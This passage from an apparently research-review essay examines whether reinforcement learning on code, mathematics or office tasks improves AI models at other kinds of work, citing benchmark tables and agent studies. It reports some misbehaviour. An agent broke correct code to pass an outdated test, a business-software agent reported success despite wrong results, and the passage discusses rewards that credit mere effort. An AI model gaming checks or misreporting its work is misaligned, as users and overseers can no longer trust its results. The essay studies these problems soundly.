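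Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, got different results with Qwen2.5-7B. Mathematics training lowered the pretrained model's average coding score from 67.5 to 60.6, and training on an arithmetic game called Countdown lowered it to 29.6. Code training lowered the pretrained model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 56.4 to 50.8, but raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 69.0 to 72.0.

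Li and colleagues inspected the pretrained model's answers and found that code training had made their format inconsistent, so the marking program often couldn't extract them. Some apparent gains or losses in reasoning are therefore changes in how the model formats its answers.

On balance, these results weigh somewhat against the claim that programming is the best general training in problem solving, because mathematics seems to be at least as good. But the programs involved are short, and a model may learn different things from fixing a large piece of software over several hours.

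In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, training on mathematics or code made the model worse at a group of professional tests that included law, medicine and finance. They also compared 18 publicly available models with the versions they started from. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on the professional tests. Small models may have too little legal knowledge for better reasoning to help, so a larger model might gain more.

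### Some skills improve after almost any training

The skill being tested can matter as much as the training subject. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 5,000 examples each of mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on the logic problems, which were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, raised the model's MATH500 score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points gained from training on mathematics.

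Logic puzzles about liars can't have taught the model much algebra, so it must have already known the mathematics and become better at using it. Mathematics training helped with logic much less than logic training helped with mathematics. It raised the logic score from 21% to 30%, while logic training raised that score to 98%.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar split across six subjects, with 3,000 training examples in each. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any subject. Performance in logic, questions about tables, and predicting what a program does without running it improved mainly after training on that same subject. The researchers think this is because pretraining data contains far more mathematics, code and science.

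Coding practice alone is therefore unlikely to produce a good contract reviewer, because reading tables is a large part of the job and was one of the skills that needed its own training. Harder tests also gained less from training on other subjects, even within mathematics and code. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on only the more difficult mathematics problems, rather than all of them, raised the score on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, by 5.9 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, by 9.2.

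In this experiment, a model trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. This gives some support to Amodei's view that developers should train on many kinds of task. The evidence was weaker for his larger claim that breadth helps with tasks outside the training collection. On two tests from outside the six subjects, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full mixture scored slightly below the best comparable model, and a 32-billion-parameter one scored above it.

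Mixing domains can also hurt performance. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that training on mathematics and puzzles together cut coding performance by 22.56%, while adding code to the mixture prevented the drop. The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% on mathematics and 41% on science. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% and 25%.

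### Chat prompts and a reward model

Companies also train models on ordinary requests that have no single right answer. They usually grade the responses with a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between answers to score new ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested separately how much the prompts and the grader matter.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on three sets of 5,000 prompts, using the same method and number of steps each time. The sets were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), and chat requests. The reward model never saw a reference answer. Only 4.4% of the chat requests (about 220) were about mathematics, though 24% were about technology and computing.

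| Prompts and grader | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
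| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The last two columns measure open-ended conversation, by how often a model judge prefers the answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

Mathematics RLVR scored far below chat training on conversation and only slightly above it on mathematics and code. The largest gains in conversation required both a reward model and open-ended prompts. Switching from a verifier to a reward model on mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Training with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions didn't close the gap in conversation either, and the resulting model scored only 30.3.

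Training on 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the improvement in mathematics and code, with scores of 76.4 on MATH500 and 83.5 on HumanEval. Conversational performance kept improving with more prompts, from 34.8 on AlpacaEval with 1,000 to 61.2 with 5,000, although the model trained on the larger set also had more training steps.

Mathematics RLVR had its clearest lead over chat training on MBPP, another test of short programs, where it scored 61.1 to 56.4, though chat training with a different reward model reached 61.4. Mathematics RLVR also led on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, by 14.3 to 11.7, but that lead may be noise. Two runs of the half-and-half mixture with different random seeds differed by 1.5 points, and in a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model, chat training led by 15.7 to 13.5. A developer can also use both methods. Training on mathematics with a verifier, then on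 chat with a reward model, gave the best MATH500 score of the 4-billion-parameter runs, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3.

These results count against a strict verifiable-first view, which holds that a model should improve at mathematics because a program can check its answers. The model improved about as much at mathematics when it trained on mostly non-mathematical requests with a grader that didn't have the answers. It was also much better at conversation after that training than after training on checkable problems.

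A looser version of the view is still defensible. A reward model is also a program that can grade many answers cheaply. Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something about correctness from its preference data, and if so, it was partly checking the mathematics. Someone who thinks progress comes where work can be graded could reasonably count chat as another kind of work that developers have learned to grade.

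The study tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered in a single turn without tools or long reasoning. Each main run used 60 rounds of 1,024 answers, or about 61,000 in total, compared with more than 100 million practice attempts for Reflection's Beam. Longer training gives a model more opportunity to find answers that get high scores from a reward model without being good.

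The conversation scores also depend on a judge that may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini as the judge instead, chat training's lead over mathematics RLVR on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13, though the order of the models stayed the same.

The size of the gains in mathematics and code also depended on the starting model. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, chat training raised the MATH500 score only from 43.6 to 47.2, and mathematics RLVR raised it to 46.8. Much of Qwen's gain may therefore have come from learning to answer questions properly. But its reasoning errors on MATH500 also fell, from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and its format errors were below 2% to begin with, so better formatting explains only part of the gain.

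### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If training on 220 chat prompts about mathematics works nearly as well as training on 5,000 competition problems, the model probably had most of its mathematical ability before that training. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR in general mainly draws out abilities that models already have.

Researchers usually test whether training only makes existing solutions more likely by giving the original model many attempts. If so, the original model should eventually solve the same problems, because it can already produce the solutions, though less often. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the untrained model already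 succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning changes models only slightly. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), its effect is concentrated in a few tokens where the model had several plausible continuations. Other researchers have recovered most of a trained model's accuracy by inserting its choices at those points into the original model's answers.

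But the trained model sometimes stays ahead however many attempts both models get. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over the original model on AIME at 64 attempts, while their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On logic-grid puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining data, both trained models solved problems that the original models didn't. They warn that such comparisons depend on settings like how much randomness the model uses.

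Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem. Mathematics training improved the success rate on a single attempt, but it usually reduced the number of mathematics problems the model solved at least once. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the same training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

They explain how both can happen with a simple model, in which a solver picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose the original model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that A and B work on the training problems. In the idealised case, training eliminates C and keeps the ratio of the other two, so A rises to 0.625 and B to 0.375. If this preference carries over to new tasks and the model carries out every strategy perfectly, then:

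- On a task where only B works, the success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%.
- On a task where only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The original model would have solved this task within 20 attempts about 99% of the time, but the trained model never will.

Training has produced transfer on one task and forgetting on the other without creating any new strategy. Making a useful but very rare strategy more common can also increase the number of tasks solved in 1,024 attempts, so even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that the model learned something new.

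They also looked directly for new strategies, and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from 16 answers by the original model to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that these approaches were new, because an approach that the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing among them.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a compromise view that training mostly improves skills the model already has but may teach it new ones near the limit of its ability. This fits how RLVR works, since a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a stronger model to help with a small number of these problems, so that some attempts succeeded and training could reinforce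 them. This increased the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary RLVR did.

The compromise fits the evidence from experiments of this size, but the largest companies train for much longer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used about 1.6 million practice answers per run, less than a sixtieth of what Reflection used for Beam. In some earlier research, models found new strategies only after prolonged training.

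If RLVR mostly draws out existing ability, that supports the general-capability view, because the ability has to come from pretraining. Pachocki would be roughly right that most modern techniques harness an intelligence that pretraining created. Coding practice would still help, but so would practice at many other things, and a developer who wanted a better contract reviewer might do well to pretrain a larger model on broader material.

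If RLVR can add new skills, that supports the verifiable-first view, especially if those skills apply mainly to tasks like the ones the model practised. Developers would then need graders for tasks involving tables, contracts and everything else that pretraining covers poorly.

The carry-over argument for coding first depends on models learning new skills from code and then using them elsewhere. In these experiments, however, the gains that spread most widely look like better use of existing knowledge, and the clearest signs of new skill appeared in work the models had practised.

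## Whether agents trained on one kind of work improve at another

Experiments with single questions can't show whether training an agent on software work makes it better at reviewing contracts, because an agent can know every answer a long job requires and still lose track of the job. Fewer experiments have trained agents on one kind of long task and tested them on another. Surge AI, which sells training data, ran two of them and reported the results in three papers.

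The three views predict different results, and the direction of training matters:

| View | Train on coding, test on office work | Train on office work, test on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding first | Large gain | Smaller gain, or none |
| General capability | Gain, larger if the training is varied | Gain, larger if the training is varied |
| Verifiable first (strict version) | Little gain | Little gain |

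The coding-first row covers only the argument that coding skills carry over to other kinds of work. This transfer gives a developer a reason to start with software only if training an agent on software helps it with office work more than training it on office work helps it with software.

### From office work to software

Ritchie and colleagues, in an experiment published in August 2026, started with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters. It could rarely finish the office tasks, so they first trained it to imitate 3,000 good attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, which covered 27 kinds of work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and similar tools. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

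The model's success rate rose from 10% to 27.5% (from 4 tasks to 11) on 40 office tasks kept out of training, and from 20.5% to 26.3% (about 42 more tasks out of 731) on SWE-Bench Pro.

The trained model solved 77 software tasks that the original had failed, so, given the net gain, it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference and each changed result were equally likely to go either way, a split of 77 to 35 would be about four standard deviations from even. Luck on individual tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although a second training run might turn out differently.

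A companion paper by Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, reports how the same trained model did on other tests:

| Test | Kind of work | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long jobs across many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real software | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Simulated customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
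| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Hard command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

All five scores rose, but they come from one training run, and Mehta and colleagues lacked the data to calculate confidence intervals for every test. Terminal-Bench 2 has only about 90 tasks, so its gain amounts to solving two or three more. Toolathlon, the test with the largest gain, also had the closest links to the training. The office tasks reused some of its tool software, and Toolathlon scores influenced the choice of both the starting model and Kimi. A second pass through the training tasks brought no improvement, and the model was getting worse by the third.

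The reward also gave credit for effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.40: 0.30 for making six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An attempt that met one criterion in ten might therefore earn 0.40 instead of 0.10. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to keep going and submit something. Mehta and colleagues raise this possibility and point to Toolathlon's office category, where the score rose from zero to 16.5% in an earlier evaluation.

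Another possible explanation is that part of the apparent transfer from office work is coding skill that Qwen picked up from Kimi. Qwen copied Kimi's working habits, and Kimi's developers had trained it as a general agent, probably on a good deal of software. Kimi may have learned some of those habits from programming. Surge AI didn't measure the two stages of training separately, so its results can't rule this out.

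### Goal-directed execution

Ritchie and colleagues explain the transfer by what they call goal-directed execution, the ability to stay on track through a job with many nested parts. They divide it into four behaviours, each of which the original model sometimes got wrong:

1. Goal formation means choosing the right next target. One task asked how often clicks on a homepage led to views of a store. The model divided clicks by views instead of views by clicks, remarked that rates above 100% were strange, and carried on.
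2. State construction means gathering the relevant facts and keeping them. For a market report, the model had to calculate growth from spreadsheet cells that contained formulas. It read the formulas as text and discarded them because they weren't numbers.
3. Goal stability means holding on to the main requirements during a smaller repair. The model had to plan a student's courses using only second-year ones. It correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, put it back while fixing an overloaded semester, and then reported that every course met the rule.
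4. Verification means checking the thing that matters. While reorganising some software, the model confirmed that the functions it had moved were available in their new place. It didn't look for code that still called them in the old one.

The same kinds of mistake appeared in office work and in software. In a programming task similar to the course-planning one, the model before training wrote a correct text parser, then broke it to pass a test written for the old behaviour. The trained model kept the correct version.

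Statistics from all 731 software tasks support the same conclusion. The share of attempts that included a formal test of the software rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model looked things up about as often as before, but repeated material fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what it read. Its changes also became much shorter, adding an average of 112 lines instead of 416.

The model did work differently, but Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a hypothesis that long office tasks taught it these behaviours and that the behaviours raised its scores. They derived the four categories from 103 software and office tasks that only the trained model solved, so those tasks can't also be used to test the categories. It would help to examine the 35 or so software tasks that the model no longer solved after training. If it failed them by forgetting requirements and skipping checks, the explanation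 would look much weaker. They also didn't train a copy of the model on an equal amount of software work, so nobody knows whether office practice is an efficient way to improve at programming or merely a possible one.

The experiment is some evidence against a strict verifiable-first view, under which training on one kind of work should do little to improve another. It fits a looser version quite well, since every office task came with a program that graded the result. After Surge AI built those graders, the model improved most at office work, gaining 17.5 points on the held-back tasks.

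### Coding practice tested on more coding

Surge AI published its second experiment, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, in October 2026. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation stage. The 1,700 training tasks included changing existing software and, in 700 cases, producing things at a command line.

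| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
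| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but together the results are convincing. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the researchers counted the pair once and estimated an overall gain of 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks. SWE-Marathon requires building complete systems, which can take an agent hours, and none of the training tasks were on that scale.

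The trained model met more of the stated requirements, broke less of the existing software, and wrote better tests. In one task, a programming language had to accept default values in both named and unnamed functions. The original model added support only for unnamed functions and tested only those. The trained model tested the named example from the instructions, then several other forms. Another task was to write a program that decompresses files, with no compressed files provided for testing, so the trained model first wrote a compressor. Even with this extra checking, the median attempt on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98.

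All of the study's tests were coding or command-line benchmarks, as the researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't show that coding practice helps with office work, despite the word "transfer" in its title. Some Terminal-Bench tasks involve science, hardware or media, but the agent always works at a command line and a program always checks the result.

Office practice added 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and coding practice added 4.7, but the two gains are hardly comparable because one model began at 20.5% and the other at 60.1%, and Surge AI trained them differently.

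The habits Kimi learned from software look a lot like the ones Qwen learned from office work. But the same company identified both sets by similar methods, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they are the same. Surge AI could test the idea fairly easily, because it has the coding-trained Kimi and 40 held-back office tasks. If software and office work teach the same habits, the coding-trained model should beat the original Kimi on those tasks.

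### From software to web and customer-service work

The nearest thing to the reverse experiment comes from Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*. They trained Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model than the ones Surge AI used, with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software-engineering tasks and nothing else. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. They then tried it on three other kinds of work:

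- On WebArena, where an agent has to use shopping sites, forums and other websites, it rose from 15.8% to 17.0%.
- On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires repeated searches through a collection of documents, it rose from 18.1% to 19.4%.
- On an early version of Terminal-Bench, it rose from 13.75% to 16.25%, or two more tasks out of 80.

Cao and colleagues say that the agent "generalizes effectively" to these tasks, which seems generous. WebArena and BrowseComp-Plus each have a little over 800 tasks, so if the results before and after training are independent samples, each difference has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points could easily be noise. The agent had learned to search more and work longer on software, and that habit seems to have carried over without helping much. It averaged 4.6 turns on each BrowseComp-Plus question, up from 3.7 before training.

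*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on only code and search did not improve scores on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks or on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two tests of using tools to operate external software. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the model, also tried training on 4,417 artificial tasks of other kinds, such as planning a three-day trip under budget rules, which improved all three scores substantially.

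This result supports the verifiable-first view, because the gains came after DeepSeek built new tasks that a program could grade. It also gives some support to the general-capability view, because the tests used tools and environments that weren't in the agent's training. It counts against the idea that coding practice is enough for general office agents. But DeepSeek didn't separate the effects of code and search, and it compared different versions of its model instead of running a controlled experiment on code alone.

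Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. It shows these gains in a graph but doesn't state their size in the text. Scale might explain the disagreement, since DeepSeek had about 25,000 coding tasks, or the two companies may have used different tests. Xiaomi still trained separate specialist models for coding, search and general tool use, then used them to teach a single final model, rather than relying on coding to produce the other skills.

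*ReTerm* (2026) comes closer to testing office work. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model at the command line, which raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 13.2 points. It also tested the model on real spreadsheet tasks and concluded that the model's advantage wasn't limited to terminal and software work. This is encouraging for the coding-first view, but spreadsheets are about the most code-like part of office work, because an agent can edit them by writing a script.

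Coding practice doesn't seem to do much harm to a model's other skills. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports adding a coding stage to a model already trained as a general agent. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.2 points, while its scores for following instructions and for competition mathematics each fell by less than half a point.

No public experiment appears to mirror Surge AI's first one by training an agent only on software and testing it on a broad range of long office jobs. The coding-first view's most important prediction about transfer is therefore mostly untested, and the closest results conflict.

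### When practice makes an agent worse elsewhere

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, studied what makes some training environments better than others for an agent's performance outside them. They used four text-only simulations: an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from two different starting points, in one simulation at a time, and tested it in the others.

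Training on one kind of work usually made the model worse at other kinds. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, its success rate in an unfamiliar setting fell after training, and in the other two it rose by 1.5 points or less. In one case, training on household tasks raised the model's household score by 47 points but cut its shopping score from 34.4% to 15.2%.

Some settings did less damage than others, and Liu and colleagues link this to two properties:

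| Training setting | Average observation (characters) | Average attempt (steps) | Rank for keeping other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| Online shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best settings gave the agent a lot to read and required long sequences of actions. Realism mattered less, since an abstract puzzle did better than household chores. But with only four settings, many other properties would fit this ranking equally well. The step counts also partly measure difficulty, because the researchers counted every failed attempt as 50 steps.

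The researchers tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read. Success rates in unfamiliar settings were between 6% and 33% higher than after training without the extra text, which suggests that richer observations help. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's success rates. The paper itself gives larger figures for three of the six comparisons.) But the model still scored lower than it had before training in 14 of 15 comparisons, so the extra text mostly reduced the harm that training did. The researchers didn't vary the length of the action sequences, so their evidence for that property is only a correlation.

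Software projects have both properties, since an agent has to read long files and error messages and take many steps. Surge AI's office tasks have them too, and Ritchie and colleagues cite the Meta study as consistent with their own explanation. On this account, practising either coding or office work should do little harm to other skills, but that doesn't explain why office practice made Qwen better at software. The difference may come from variety, since Surge AI trained on 27 kinds of work and Liu and colleagues on one setting at a time. A model with 122 billion parameters may also have more dormant knowledge of software to draw on than one with 8 billion. Either explanation would fit the general-capability view, but neither study tested them.

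Liu and colleagues also found that a stage of imitation before reinforcement learning protected the skills it covered but made others more likely to be lost. Later training on other tasks cut the model's Sokoban score by about a third after such a stage, but raised it slightly without one. Surge AI's imitation stage covered only office work, so by the same pattern Qwen should have become worse at software. It improved instead, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from small models in simple settings to larger agents.

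### The missing comparison

Dividing the gain on unfamiliar work by the gain on practised work gives a rough comparison of the two directions. Office practice gave Qwen 17.5 points on office tasks and 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a ratio of about one third. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, software practice gave 15 points on software and 1.2 on websites, a ratio of about one twelfth. Taken at face value, office practice carried over better than software practice, the opposite of what the coding-first view requires. But the models differ in size and age, points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, and the web gain is too small to measure reliably.

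In a fair comparison, researchers would train one copy of a model on software and another on office work, spend the same amount on each, and test both copies on both kinds of work. They would repeat the training several times and add a third copy trained on a mixture of the two. If training on software greatly improved office work, but training on office work did little for software, the result would support solving coding first. Large gains in both directions would support the general-capability view, especially if the copy trained on the mixture did best on some third kind of work. Small gains outside the work each copy was trained on would favour building more graders.

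Companies that build large models have little commercial reason to train an agent on one kind of work and test it on another, because they want one agent that can do everything. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi combined coding, general workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity in a single training run, and scores rose in all four areas. The run cost $2.6 million for the larger of its two models. To find out how much the coding tasks contributed to the higher score on general workflows, Xiaomi would have to train the model again without the coding tasks.

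## How coding agents do at other kinds of work

Researchers still lack a controlled study comparing practice on coding with practice on office work, but many people have informally tested coding agents on work other than programming. Their experience shows how well coding agents can do outside software, though it can't show where the agents' skills came from.

### From coding tools to office tools

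Anthropic released Claude Code for programmers, who used it for programming and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* says the company's own marketing and data teams also started using Claude Code instead of the ordinary chat window, because it could handle longer jobs such as building tools or mining data. On 12 January 2026 the company launched Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program.

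A Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder and describes the result they want. Claude makes a plan, then reads, edits and creates files in that folder. Anthropic's examples include sorting and renaming downloads, turning screenshots into an expense spreadsheet, and drafting a report from scattered notes. Cowork is built on the same foundations as Claude Code. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) wrote on launch day that he had long considered Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", and that it mostly needed a different interface.

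OpenAI took the same route a few months later. In April, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that run on Codex and can be shared across a team. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes as having Codex technology built in. ChatGPT Work can spend hours turning a request into spreadsheets, slides or documents. OpenAI began merging the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on the same day.

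Neither company had to invent a new kind of agent, which somewhat supports Laskin's idea that code can operate most other software. But both also added ways of working that don't depend on code. Cowork can use a browser and connect to outside services, and ChatGPT Work can click and type in desktop applications. *Agents' Last Exam* made a similar change so that coding agents could attempt professional tasks. One of its methods gives the model clicks and keystrokes as ordinary tools, alongside the command line.

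The history of these products is also mostly about their harnesses. ChatGPT Work launched with GPT-5.6, a general model, and OpenAI didn't say how much of the model's skill with spreadsheets came from training on code.

### What the usage figures show

In June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) says this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. At OpenAI, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's tokens through August 2025 and more than 85% of their output tokens by June 2026, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The legal, finance and recruiting departments switched to Codex around April 2026.

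These figures show that people want such agents, but they are weak evidence that the agents do the work well:

- An agent usually writes far more text than a chatbot does in answering one question, so its share of tokens overstates its share of jobs.
- OpenAI estimates that 25.6% of sampled individual users had asked Codex for something that would take a person over eight hours. That counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them. A model also estimated the hours, and OpenAI warns that the figures are only directional.
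- OpenAI's employees have easy access to the product and an obvious reason to favour it.
- Some of the growth is programming by new people. Over a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding.

People may also adopt a tool and then spend a lot of time fixing its output. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) raised this worry about "workslop" when Cowork launched. Anthropic answered that Cowork has the same architecture as Claude Code, which engineers wouldn't trust if its output needed constant cleanup. That answer assumes that an agent that is reliable at software will also be reliable at office work. Programmers have tests that catch many of the agent's mistakes, but a manager reading a draft budget usually has no equivalent.

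### A coding agent in business software

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo to see where a coding agent breaks down. Odoo is a widely used program that holds a firm's sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff records. The agent had only a command line, so it had to do everything by writing and running code. The researchers gave it a database login and basic examples of five kinds of record, and left it to work out the rest. A program then compared the database with the correct final state to check whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best plan, linked the records properly and followed the company's written rules.

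With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as entering an order, choosing the cheapest vendor or issuing an invoice. The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios that ranged from easy to very hard, and performance broke down as they added constraints.

In one sample task, a customer wants 40 office chairs within 7 days and has $12,000 to spend, while another wants 30 within 10 days and has $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on supplies and leave its list price unchanged. Both budgets allow at most $300 a chair, so the chairs can cost the company at most 0.75 × $300 = $225 each on average. The agent has to find out how many chairs are in stock, what it would cost to make more, and which vendors can deliver the parts in time. It also has to divide the available chairs between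 the two customers.

The failures were often odd. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to buy only from American vendors. Every vendor's record had a country field, but the agent wrote a program that searched the vendor's name for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The program ran without errors, but it would have approved a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and rejected an Ohio firm called Smith & Sons.

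In another scenario, the agent had to scrap some circuit boards with condensation damage. It decided that damp boards must be in a fridge, searched the database for a fridge that didn't exist, and then assumed somebody had already thrown the boards away. It also split up an employee's holiday despite a rule that days off had to be consecutive. It reported success in nearly every case.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is translating between business rules and code. An agent has to turn a policy into a precise goal, inspect the records, decide what should happen and then write code that does exactly that. It gets plenty of feedback on the code, since a misspelled field name produces an error at once, but almost no feedback on the business decision, because Odoo accepts an order from the wrong vendor. The researchers suspect that training on code makes this worse by teaching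 agents to treat a job as finished once the program runs.

If they are right, coding practice can also teach a model a bad habit that carries over to other kinds of work. This part of the explanation is a guess, because they didn't compare models with different training. Their results do show that skill with code mattered. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Sonnet 4.5's, but it made more mistakes in its requests to Odoo and scored lower on all four measures.

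The study was small, used models that are more than a year old and gave them a very plain harness. Some of the harder allocation problems were also difficult for people to solve without a computer. But newer agents show a similar gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave two of them an office-skills exam on which the reference score for people was 95.5%. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, even though both agents' code ran without errors 98–99% of the time. Most of the lost marks must have come from code that ran but did the wrong thing or didn't do enough.

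### Whether the best coding models lead elsewhere

The largest independent comparison across fields is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The models are now old, and the team has paused adding new ones, according to Princeton University's *HAL*.

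The findings about behaviour may hold true for longer than the rankings. Kapoor and colleagues examined records of attempts on one benchmark of web research and two of scientific computing. Agents that checked their results, for instance by writing a test or comparing sources, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and some tasks may be both easier to do and easier to check. Still, checking is one of the habits coding is supposed to teach, and here it accompanied success on research questions as well as programs. On two of the three benchmarks, agents also broke an explicit instruction in the final answer in more than 60% of failed attempts.

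*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simulated consumer, business and workplace applications covering 354 narrow domains. Every model used the same tools, so the differences in scores come mainly from the models. On the 644 hardest tasks, the success rates were 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, 57.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 56.8% for the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and 56.5% for GPT-5.5. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of these four models means very little.

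Sonnet 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 overall, but on 106 tasks that employees in many industries do, it completed 51 and GPT-5.5 completed 62. The researchers also sorted the errors that Claude Opus 4.7 made. Poor planning accounted for 36.7% and violating constraints for 16.5%, while another 31% came mostly from giving up early or failing to reconsider. Direct mistakes in using tools were much less common. The agent in Odoo had failed in much the same way.

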